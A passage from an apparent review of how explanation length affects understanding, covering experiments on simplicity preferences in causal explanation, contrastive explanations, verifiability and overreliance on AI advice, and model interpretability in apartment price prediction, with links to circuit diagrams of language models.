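A longer rule can also contain information that a shorter one lacks, even when both pick out the same cases. The rule "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to recognise an elephant, but someone who has never seen one would learn more from a list that also mentioned its size, grey skin, tusks and big ears. In the loan example, one rule might identify most refused applicants, while a longer description of what they have in common would give a better picture of who they are.

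The researchers then ran five online experiments, with 390 participants and 2,958 judgments. The first used 158 pairs of rules that software had learned from data about road accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. Each pair had a short rule and a long one that covered about as many cases, and in most pairs the two were about equally accurate. For example, one short rule classed a mushroom as edible if it had a certain smell, while the longer rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. Participants rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale. The researchers chose topics that participants would understand without knowing enough to judge whether a rule was true.

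In a second experiment, participants first took a quiz to check that they understood "and" in the logical sense. In everyday speech, "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, not just the people who belong to both. Someone who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition lets in more cases. The table gives the correlation between rule length and plausibility, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if people found longer rules more plausible.

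| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments in first experiment | Correlation in first experiment | Correlation after the quiz on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | Not reported |
| Quality of life | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | Not reported |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In the first experiment, people preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and length made no detectable difference for accidents or films. The quiz removed the preference for cities but not for mushrooms. But 31 per cent of people failed the quiz for cities and 44 per cent failed the one for mushrooms, compared with 11 and 13 per cent for the ordinary quizzes in the first experiment. The two groups may therefore have differed in more than their reading of "and". The mushroom result also comes from only ten pairs.

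A third experiment showed participants how accurate each film rule was and how many films it covered. They preferred rules with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no detectable effect. In one pair, the short rule was correct for about 52 per cent of 995 films, and the long rule for about 53 per cent of 55 films. A difference of one percentage point means very little when one rule covers only 55 films. People who read a circuit's faithfulness score might also pay too little attention to how many inputs the researchers tested.

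These results count against the idea that people generally find short rules more convincing. They also fit poorly with the preference for simple explanations that Messeri and Crockett describe. In both cases, though, an explanation's persuasiveness can change while its accuracy stays the same. Participants never had to apply the rules, so the study measured preference, the lowest-ranked measure, and can't show whether longer rules help anyone predict what a model will do.

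Fürnkranz and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. In one, people answered questions about larger models more slowly and less accurately. In another, students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject (employment) and harder when they did not (contact lenses). In a third, doctors rejected some rules as too short. If the right length depends on the reader, we would expect preferences to vary in this way with the subject and the reader.

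### Explanations as answers to questions

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

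"Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean "instead of leaving it closed" or "instead of turning on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers the first question but not the second, because being hot would also have been a reason to turn on the air conditioning.

People also expect an explanation to select one or two causes of an event, even though there may be countless others. Miller's example is a system that sorts pictures of insects and spiders by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. If someone asks why it called a picture a beetle and not a spider, "because it has six legs" is enough. This answer does not fully explain why the animal is a beetle, since flies and bees also have six legs, but the person asked only about spiders.

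Selecting causes in this way is different from compressing a whole mechanism. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan using a model that gives one point for each of four criteria the applicant meets and approves anyone with at least three points.

| | Applicant this year | Same applicant last year | Her colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enough income | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low enough debts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
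| No missed payments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long enough in work | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision | Refused | Approved | Approved |

If the applicant asks why the bank refused her this year after approving her last year, the answer is that her debts have grown. If she asks why it refused her but approved her colleague, the answer is that he has been in work longer. Each answer is true and names a single cause, but it doesn't answer the other question. Her debts can't explain why the bank approved her colleague and not her, because his are too high as well.

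A compressed explanation, by contrast, is meant to cover as many of the bank's decisions as possible in few words. It might still be the single rule about income, if income settles most cases. This applicant's income is high enough, so the rule would wrongly predict that the bank had approved her. The rule can therefore be a good summary of the model without explaining why the bank rejected her.

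The distinction applies to circuits too. The circuit for closing quotations is a compressed account of a whole mechanism, but someone who wants to know why the model produced a double mark instead of a single one mainly needs to know about one neuron, which signals the type of mark. Miller similarly argues that, for AI systems in general, displaying the chain of causes isn't the same as explaining a decision, even if the chain is short enough to display, because the reader still has to find the part that answers their question.

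Selecting which causes to mention also has risks. If the bank mentions only her debts, the applicant may wrongly assume that it refuses everyone with high debts. She may also not realise that another year in the same job could get her approved. The person who selects the cause may not share her interests either. Miller himself notes that an explainer who mainly wants to win someone's trust might do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one, which is close to what critics of short explanations fear.

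It can also be hard to know which foil a person has in mind. Miller thinks a system may have to ask or guess, because a full answer to "why this instead of anything else?" would have to list every cause. Some philosophers deny that every question has a foil. A person who is curious about how something fits into the world may want the whole chain of causes. An auditor who asks how the loan model treats applicants in general is in a similar position, and a compressed description may suit them better than any number of answers to individual applicants.

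### The cost of checking

Even a reader with a clear question may not use an explanation to check an answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, the argument is that a person checks when

$$p \times v > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $v$ is the value of catching the error and $c$ is the cost of checking. A shorter explanation then helps only if it lowers $c$.

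The researchers tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones, which people could solve themselves with less effort.

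Another study gave the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which readers had to trace through the maze themselves. They relied on the AI's wrong answers more than people who saw the path highlighted did, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. The list and the highlighting described the same route, so the difference must come from how hard each was to use.

A small exploratory study came closer to testing length. When the answer was wrong, 16 people saw a highlighted path that stopped where it hit a wall, which did not clearly work better than showing the full path. Another 15 people saw the full path with the part beyond the wall in blue, and none accepted a wrong answer. Fifteen people are too few to show that overreliance can disappear, but pointing out the error seems to have helped more than leaving out the rest of the path.

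People also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, checking an answer is worth at most 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. The same explanation may therefore help a well-motivated reader but not somebody in a hurry.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Solving a maze can take a long search, but checking a proposed path only requires following it. Most explanations in the experiments the paper reviews don't make the AI's answer easier to check. They list the features that influenced the AI, and those features can be sensible even when the answer is wrong.

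Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such benefit, and in the remaining three the AI's answers and confidence scores had produced it even without explanations. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted them, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgment.

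Fok and Weld also describe a case in which a longer explanation should be better. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI labels one as the closest. Drawing the shortest path to that exit doesn't help much, because the reader can't tell whether another exit is closer. They predict that drawing the shortest paths to all three would help, though they did not test this.

In other cases a short extract is enough, as when one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia confirms where Albert Einstein was born. But a few highlighted phrases from a film review aren't enough to show that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

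The argument applies less well when nobody can check the answer. An officer who hears that the loan model refused an applicant because of her debts can look up the debts, but can't check whether she would have repaid the loan. Even if two applicants have identical records, one may repay and the other may not. Fok and Weld also limit their claim to individual decisions, for which they think verifiability matters more than faithfulness. For example, a path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit in some other way. But someone deciding whether to keep a whole system in use needs to know how it will behave on unchecked cases, and an unfaithful explanation could be dangerous there.

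### Where the three views disagree

Under all three views, short explanations can be good or bad. The views differ on six points that experiments can at least partly settle.

| Disputed point | The shortest accurate description is best | Short explanations mislead | The right length depends on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people count as simple | Few parts or few bits | Whatever gives a feeling of insight | Few causes, chosen to answer a question |
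| Whether short accounts improve prediction | Yes, because readers have less to remember | Readers may become more confident without predicting better | Yes for the question in hand, but perhaps not for other cases |
| Whether readers notice their own gaps | This matters little if the tolerance is strict | Usually not, and brevity makes it harder | They can if checking is cheap |
| Who the reader is | Compression helps anyone who can unpack the description | Even experts fall for illusions | A different reader may need a different explanation |
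| What a short account omits | Redundant detail and a few exceptions | Sometimes the very facts that would change the reader's mind | Causes that don't bear on the question |
| Whether decisions improve | They should, because understanding improves | They may get worse, because readers stop looking | They improve when the explanation makes errors easier to catch |

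## Which explanations people judge simple, good and true

What people count as simple is one of the easier of these points to test, because experimenters can invent a world where two explanations are possible and set how likely each one is. Psychologists have done this many times, mostly with imaginary diseases. Participants judge the explanations but don't have to use them, so the results show which explanations people like and which they believe, not how well they could predict anything from them.

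### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to act as doctors on a planet with 750 aliens. An alien called Treda has sore minttels (an invented body part) and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection does the reverse. Nothing else causes either symptom, so Treda could have Tritchet's alone or the other two diseases together. The students chose the explanation they found "most satisfying". Lombrozo counted an explanation as simpler if it named fewer diseases.

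When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease. That choice is sensible if all three diseases are about equally rare, and 39 per cent of those students said that one disease was more likely than two. Another group chose between two single diseases that each caused both symptoms, and 92 per cent picked the more common one. People therefore cared about probability as well as simplicity, and Lombrozo's next experiment put the two in conflict.

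This time 144 students also learned how many aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had Tritchet's, 268 had Morad's and 280 had a Humel infection. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, compares the explanations as follows:

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(M,H \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid M,H)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(M,H)}$$

$S$ stands for the two symptoms, $T$ for Tritchet's, and $M,H$ for having both Morad's and Humel. The first fraction on the right compares the likelihoods, meaning how strongly each explanation leads us to expect the symptoms. The second compares the priors, meaning how probable each explanation was before anyone examined Treda. Both explanations guarantee the symptoms, so the first fraction equals 1. If having one disease doesn't affect the chance of having another, the second is:

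$$\frac{50/750}{(268/750) \times (280/750)} \approx \frac{0.067}{0.133} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

About 50 aliens have Tritchet's, the rare disease, and about 100 have both of the common ones. Having both common diseases is therefore about twice as likely, but two-thirds of the students still chose the rare one.

The next table gives results for several versions. The second column shows the percentage of students who would choose the single disease if choices matched the odds, so that a third of students chose an explanation with a one-in-three chance of being right. Students who always picked the likelier explanation would choose the single disease only in the first row. The last column comes from a later experiment in which students saw individual aliens instead of numbers.

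| Odds, one disease to two | Expected from the odds | Chose one disease, given numbers | Chose one disease, shown aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 61% | Not tested |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo fitted a curve to the results from all eight versions with numbers. The students behaved as if they had started out thinking the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6), and had then taken the numbers into account more or less correctly. The factor of four describes the group's starting point. Some students chose two diseases when the odds were nearly even, while others still chose one disease when the odds were ten to one against it. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019)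 therefore makes the switch sound sharper than it was when it describes people as rejecting the complex explanation unless it was at least four times as probable.

Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the reason. Lombrozo also gave the students a maths problem that required the same kind of multiplication, and 69 per cent solved it. The students who solved it were hardly any more likely than the others to choose the two diseases.

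### Memory and missing numbers

In the experiment with individual aliens, 108 students saw test results for 75 aliens per disease and later estimated how common each disease was. About 7 per cent of the aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms. When the odds were two to one against that disease, students who had chosen it anyway estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, while those who had chosen the pair of diseases estimated 8 per cent. At ten to one against, the averages were 29 and 10 per cent. The second difference was not statistically significant on its own, but the two results together were. The students did not misjudge the other diseases in this way, and the error disappeared when the single disease was a reasonable choice. Lombrozo concluded that committing to an unlikely explanation had probably distorted the students' memory of the evidence.

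The preference for one disease largely went away when students no longer had to work out the odds. In a final experiment, Lombrozo told some of them that about 73 aliens had both diseases and 50 had the single one. Of these students, 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent of those who saw the same base rates without the figure of 73. Among students asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one, 46 per cent chose the single disease, a smaller drop that could have been due to chance.

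An experiment with children also suggests that people rely on simplicity when they can't easily judge the odds. Bonawitz and Lombrozo, in *Occam's Rattle* (2012), showed four- and five-year-olds a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter pretended to knock over a bag of chips so that one or two fell into the toy, and both parts came on. When a blue chip was exactly as likely as a red and a green one, eight of 16 children said a blue chip had fallen in and only one said a red and a green. The others mostly gave mixtures such as blue and red. When a red and a green chip were six times as likely as a blue one, ten children named the pair and five named the blue chip.

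Adults who saw the same toy showed no preference for the single chip. Ten of 16 named the pair when the odds were equal, and 15 did when the odds were six to one in the pair's favor. Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that the adults could work out which explanation was more likely, so they did not need to rely on simplicity.

This is an argument for telling readers directly how often each explanation of an AI system holds, instead of giving them figures to combine. That may not be enough. In an experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues, people who read rules about films took little notice of how many films each rule covered. But a reader who has only a neat diagram and a vague sense that the model is complicated is in much the same position as Lombrozo's students before they learned the figure of 73.

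### Causes named and causes left unexplained

Counting diseases is only one way to measure simplicity. Suppose someone is tired and losing weight. Insomnia would explain the tiredness, and a poor appetite would explain the weight loss. A doctor could stop there or add that depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite. Adding depression increases the number of causes from two to three, but reduces the number of unexplained causes from two to one.

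Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), call the first count node simplicity and the second root simplicity. An explanation is node-simpler if it names fewer causes, and root-simpler if it leaves fewer of them unexplained. In Lombrozo's original experiments the two counts were always equal, because none of the diseases caused another. Pacer and Lombrozo designed two sets of diseases for which the counts differed.

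In the chain, Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which causes the symptoms. In the diamond, Hummel's can cause both Tritchet's and Morad's, which together cause the symptoms. Aliens can also develop Tritchet's and Morad's without having Hummel's. Participants could choose the full explanation, which began with Hummel's, or a shorter one, in which the alien did not have Hummel's and developed the later disease or diseases independently.

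| Structure | Causes named, full against shorter | Causes unexplained, full against shorter | Chose the full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 against 1 | 1 against 1 | 44% |
| Diamond | 3 against 2 | 1 against 2 | 83% |

People were about evenly split on the chain, where both explanations leave the same number of causes unexplained, and strongly preferred the longer explanation of the diamond. If they wanted as few causes as possible, they would have favoured the shorter explanation both times. Only 36 people's answers counted in this experiment, but a second one, with 291 people, had similar results.

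The second experiment also tested whether participants were simply choosing the more probable explanation, since they might have thought it an unlikely coincidence for an alien to catch Tritchet's and Morad's separately. Pacer and Lombrozo showed them 120 aliens, with coloured boxes marking which diseases each one had. In one version of the diamond, 36 aliens had Tritchet's and Morad's without Hummel's, and 18 had all three. If choices had matched those frequencies, about a third of participants would have chosen the full explanation, but 69 per cent did. With the chain, choices closely matched the frequencies, with no added preference for either explanation.

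In a third experiment, again on memory, some participants chose an explanation before estimating how many aliens had each combination of diseases, and others estimated first. When the evidence did not favour the full explanation, people who had already chosen it overestimated the evidence for it more than people who chose it after estimating. This is better evidence than Lombrozo's that choosing an explanation can itself distort memory, because only the order of the tasks differed.

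Pacer and Lombrozo excluded about half of the people recruited for the four experiments for failing checks on whether they had read the instructions carefully. The main results held under looser checks, though these brought back only some of the excluded people. Participants rarely mentioned simplicity when they explained their choices. In the first experiment only 11 per cent did, and some of them had chosen the explanation with more unexplained causes. Root simplicity may influence people's judgments without being what they mean by "simple".

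### What the two counts mean for circuits

The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing a quotation in Python has roughly the shape of the diamond. The opening mark produces two signals, one for its position and one for its type, and the model needs both to choose the closing mark. Leaving out the attention head that combines the signals, the graph is:

```
                 ┌──> position signal ──┐
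opening mark ────┤                      ├──> closing mark
                 └──> type signal ──────┘
```

A researcher could shorten this description from the middle or from the beginning:

| Description | Causes named | Causes unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Opening mark and both signals | 3 | 1 |
| Opening mark only | 1 | 1 |
| Both signals only | 2 | 2 |

Removing the signals leaves one cause instead of three, but the description is no simpler in the sense Pacer and Lombrozo's participants responded to, because the opening mark is unexplained either way. The description also no longer contains anything about how the model works. Removing the opening mark makes the description shorter but less root-simple, because the two signals now look as if they arose separately. Both changes would count as improvements in a search for the circuit with the fewest nodes or edges, provided the result stayed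 within the tolerance.

This argument extends a finding about everyday causes, such as diseases, to circuits, where nobody has tested it. Even with diseases, the experiments compared explanations with and without the first cause but never removed a cause from the middle. Pacer and Lombrozo themselves suggest that the number of nodes may matter more when there are very many possible causes, as in deep learning models with over a million parameters, because people can't keep track of them all.

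The roots of a circuit are also hard to identify. Everything a language model does with a text depends on that text, so a diagram that starts with the text could have a single root, however many components it contains. If the diagram starts at a later layer, every component in that layer may be a root. To test root simplicity on circuits, researchers would first have to decide where an explanation should begin, which they wouldn't need to do to count edges.

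### When people prefer the complex explanation

The preference for simplicity can also reverse. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a one-cause explanation with a two-cause explanation. Their preference depended on how the causes produced their effects.

| How the causes work | Which explanation people favoured |
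|---|---|
| One cause accounts for two independent effects, or two causes account for them | The simple one, strongly |
| One cause accounts for a single effect, or two causes produce it jointly | The simple one, modestly |
| One cause accounts for a single effect, or two causes that could each produce it alone | The complex one |

The last result makes some sense if causes are unreliable, because the second cause then acts as a backup. If each cause independently produces the effect 70 per cent of the time, at least one will produce it 91 per cent of the time. When participants learned how common and reliable the causes were, and the two explanations were equal in both respects, the preference for the simple explanation weakened and the preference for the complex one sometimes reversed. People's assumptions about probability therefore seem to explain much of both preferences.

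Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, review other studies that found a preference for complex explanations. These include one by Zemla and colleagues (2017) and several in which people rated how complex an explanation seemed, such as Lim and Oppenheimer's (2020). Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people match complexity, expecting a complicated event to have a complicated explanation. These findings do not directly contradict Lombrozo's, because the studies mostly used different tasks and materials from the disease experiments, and an explanation can seem complex without naming many causes. But if people do match complexity, someone who thinks of a language model as immensely complicated might distrust a diagram with a dozen parts because it is so small.

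Johnson and colleagues offer an account that allows for both preferences. They ask us to imagine a plane crash that was due either to a failed landing system or to failures of both the wings and the engine. If each failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance and they are independent, the single failure is 1,000 times as likely as the double one. But suppose witnesses also saw black smoke coming from the engine before the crash. If the landing system alone would lead to a crash with smoke only once in 10,000 cases, while the double failure would always do so, Bayes' rule gives:

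$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1} \times \frac{1/1{,}000}{1/1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10}$$

The complex explanation is now ten times as likely. It also has the shorter total description. An event with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to state, so the single failure takes about 10 bits and the double failure about 20. But the single failure needs another 13 bits to account for the smoke, which brings its total to about 23. The longer explanation therefore compresses the evidence better, as the four loan rules compressed the bank's decisions better than one rule did.

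People can seldom do this calculation, because they don't know the probabilities. Johnson and colleagues argue that people instead use two rules of thumb, treating simplicity as a sign of a high prior probability and complexity as a sign of a good fit to the evidence. They call these opponent heuristics because one favours simple explanations and the other favours complex ones. In earlier experiments on drawing curves through points, people thought that more complex curves lay closer to the data even when they did not.

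In five studies, Johnson and colleagues found direct evidence for both rules of thumb. The preference for simplicity was stronger when causes always produced their effects than when they did so only sometimes, and stronger for physical systems than for social ones. They had expected the difference between physical and social systems because people tend to think that physical events have few causes and social events have many. It is unclear which expectations people would bring to a chatbot, which is a machine but talks like a person. A reader who thinks of it as a machine might accept a one-cause explanation of its behaviour that another reader would find implausible.

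Not every experiment has supported the idea that complexity signals a good fit. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked people how likely an alien with a given disease or pair of diseases would be to show both symptoms. On average they said 81 per cent for the single disease and 66 per cent for the pair, the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues had found. In a follow-up, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to wording, since the two sets of scenarios implied different things about whether the symptoms tended to occur together. A fixed rule of thumb would not easily explain this sensitivity to wording, and participants' judgments shifted in the direction probability theory recommends.

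### Why people favour simplicity

If simplicity is only a cue to truth, it should stop mattering once people know the relevant probabilities. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested this in 2022 with two groups of 233 people. In each group, some people rated how probable an explanation was and others rated how satisfying it was, on scales from 0 to 100. The first group estimated the priors and likelihoods themselves, while the second group read the first group's estimates. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo then calculated how many points the simpler explanation gained beyond what the priors and likelihoods could account for.

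| Judgment | Advantage when people estimated the probabilities | Advantage when people read the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| How probable the explanation is | 28 points | 13 points |
| How satisfying it is | 28 points | 24 points |

Reading the probabilities halved the simpler explanation's advantage in judgments of truth, so people seem to use simplicity partly as a substitute for a calculation they find difficult. But it hardly affected how satisfying they found the simpler explanation. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest that people may also like simple explanations because they are pleasing or easy to process. Someone can therefore find a short explanation more satisfying without having more reason to believe it. This is a problem for any study that uses satisfaction ratings to show that a compressed explanation of an AI system is good, since the ratings could go up just because the explanation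 is short.

People might also favour simple explanations, such as those with a single cause, because they generally like efficient means, just as they favour doing a job in few steps. This would help to explain why people can find an explanation satisfying even when they have been given the odds against it, since an efficient way of producing an outcome is not necessarily how the outcome came about.

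Pacer and Lombrozo see the preference as more useful. They think explanations with few unexplained causes compress information about a system into a form that people can remember, pass on and act on. Someone who knows that depression is causing both the insomnia and the poor appetite can predict both and may be able to treat both at once. If this is right, people should care more about a root cause that reliably produces its effects. In their fourth experiment, they varied how often Hummel's disease led to the other two, from just under half the time to about 95 per cent of the time, without changing how strongly the evidence supported each explanation. People chose the full explanation more often when the link was stronger.

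This comes close to Wilkenfeld's idea that compression is valuable when people can use it to generate information. But Pacer and Lombrozo point out that standard measures of compression, such as the length of the shortest program that reproduces some data, contain no information about causes. These measures therefore do not distinguish a cause an engineer could change from a pattern that is merely easy to encode. Their experiment also measured which explanation people preferred, but did not ask them to use it to predict or treat anything.

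### Ignoring what an explanation rules out

The *Inside Ockham's Razor* experiments, with 982 participants, examine one way the preference goes wrong. In one example, an old clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs always cause both problems, worn gears always cause slow running, and a winding malfunction always causes skipped hours. The explanation "misplaced spring-plugs" could either leave open whether the clock also has the other two faults or rule them out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo call the first reading agnostic and the second atheist, terms they borrow from the philosopher Elliott Sober.

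The difference matters when faults are common. Suppose each fault is present in 80 per cent of clocks, independently of the others.

| Reading | Spring-plugs | Gears and winding | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | The simple explanation |
| Atheist | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% | The complex explanation |

On the atheist reading, the simple explanation requires two common faults to be missing and the complex one requires only one, so the complex explanation is four times as likely. If each fault were present in only 20 per cent of clocks, the simple explanation would be four times as likely.

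Vrantsidis and Lombrozo stated which faults were absent, asking people to compare "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)" with the alternative. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favour the simple explanation, the average judgment after people learned of the clock's problems was 1.84 when faults were rare. When faults were common, it should have been about −1.84 but was 1.13, so people still preferred the simple explanation when it was the wrong answer. Among the people who saw both kinds of case, 43 per cent favoured the simple explanation throughout, and only 14 per cent correctly switched to the alternative when faults were common.

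Making the absences contribute to the outcome helped. In one version of a later experiment, participants had to explain the total power use of a factory whose machines were either on or off. In another version, each machine was in either high-power or low-power mode, and even low-power mode used some electricity. A total of 110 watts could mean that machine A was on high (100 watts) with B and C on low (5 watts each), or that B and C were on high (50 watts each) with A on low (10 watts).

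With this wording, people's judgments reversed almost completely, from 2.19 when high power was rare to −1.89 when it was common. When the machines were simply off, the average fell from 2.52 to only −0.90. The arithmetic was much the same in both versions, so a general belief that causes are rare could not explain the difference. Both explanations in the low-power version involved three active machines, so some people may still have preferred the simpler explanation for other reasons.

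An explanation that uses a minimal circuit also depends on what is absent, because the circuit performs the behaviour with everything outside it ablated. In the full model, those other components are active. A reader who takes the diagram to mean only "these parts are involved" misses that the researchers tested them with the rest ablated, just as many of the participants seem to have overlooked the absent faults in the clock. The factory experiment suggests labelling the ablated components with what they normally do, instead of leaving them off the diagram. This would make the explanation longer, and whether it would help people read circuits is untested.

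## Whether smaller models and explanations help people predict behaviour

The people who judged explanations of alien diseases and broken clocks never had to use them. In other experiments, researchers gave people a working model or a set of rules and asked them to predict its output. Some of these experiments varied how much people had to read, which directly tests whether a shorter description helps.

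### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting any data. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, usually with help from a model. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway.

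The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants saw either its workings or only its answers. This made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. The two-feature model worked like this, in dollars:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet therefore comes to $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The eight-feature model used the same figures for bathrooms and floor area but added smaller adjustments for the other six features. The researchers chose ten ordinary apartments on which the two models gave the same rounded price, so everyone who had a model saw the same prices and only the description of the model differed.

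For each apartment, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The table shows average errors and differences in the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants.

| Thousands of dollars | Two features, visible | Eight features, visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
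| Error in guessing the model's price | 132 | 261 | 206 | 239 | – |
| Difference between own estimate and the model's price | 155 | 164 | 144 | 151 | – |
| Error of own estimate against the real selling price | 233 | 248 | 232 | 234 | 331 |

People who saw the workings of the small model predicted its behaviour far better than the other three groups did. Their advantage was about 0.9 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave a similar result.

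This is good evidence that short descriptions help people predict what a model will do. It also shows that a long description can be worse than none. People who saw all eight coefficients made larger errors than people who saw none of the model's workings and judged only from ten practice apartments. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments.

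A pilot for a later experiment suggests that people can also remember a small model and apply it themselves. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the small model's workings on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's predictions. We would expect this from Wilkenfeld's account of understanding, since these people could use a short formula to generate answers about new apartments.

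Predicting the model better did not help people use it better. On the ordinary apartments, where following the model was a good idea, the researchers found no detectable difference in how closely people followed the small visible model and the hidden eight-feature model. They had expected people to follow the small visible one more closely. Every group would have done better by copying the model, even though its displayed prices were wrong by an average of about 165,000 dollars. In the first experiment, people who saw the small model's workings reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.23 standard deviations). The difference shrank to 0.07 standard deviations in the second experiment.

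### Missing a large mistake

Two unusual apartments followed the ten ordinary ones. The researchers had made up the stranger one, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The small model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 if it had only one bathroom.

People who could see the model's workings were worse at correcting this mistake, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to be better. Average estimates in the four groups ranged from 1.25 to 1.48 million dollars, and people who saw the workings stayed closer to the model's inflated price. The gap was about 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second. These effects are much smaller than the gain in prediction, but in real use a few large mistakes may matter more than many ordinary cases.

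The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for 649,000 dollars, but the small model predicted 1.19 million. People with no model made the smallest errors in estimating its price, and people who saw a model's workings made larger errors than people who saw only its answers.

In a third experiment, 1,000 participants first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments on their own. They then met the model and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

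$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised one and $m$ is the price the model predicts. The score is 0 if the person ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its price. Again, people followed the small visible model no more closely than the large hidden one, but this time those who saw the workings corrected the large mistakes about as well as everyone else.

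### Testing the overload explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that one reason for the change may be that a screen full of coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people looked at each apartment before any coefficients appeared, so they were more likely to have noticed the three bathrooms.

The second possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's price remained on the screen while they gave their own estimates. Someone who could predict the small model well would have guessed about 1.5 million dollars for the three-bathroom apartment, which might have raised their own estimate. People who could not see the model's workings tended to guess its price too low, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout, and these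 lower guesses may have kept them from repeating its mistake.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed this source of anchoring by dropping the guessing step. Everyone used the two-feature model, with its workings either visible or hidden. For two apartments, half of the participants also saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. One was the three-bathroom apartment from before, and the other had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet.

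Without the warning, people again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices if they saw its workings, by about 0.37 standard deviations for the larger apartment and 0.35 for the smaller. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one it fell to about 0.16, which could be due to chance. The warning also improved people's estimates overall.

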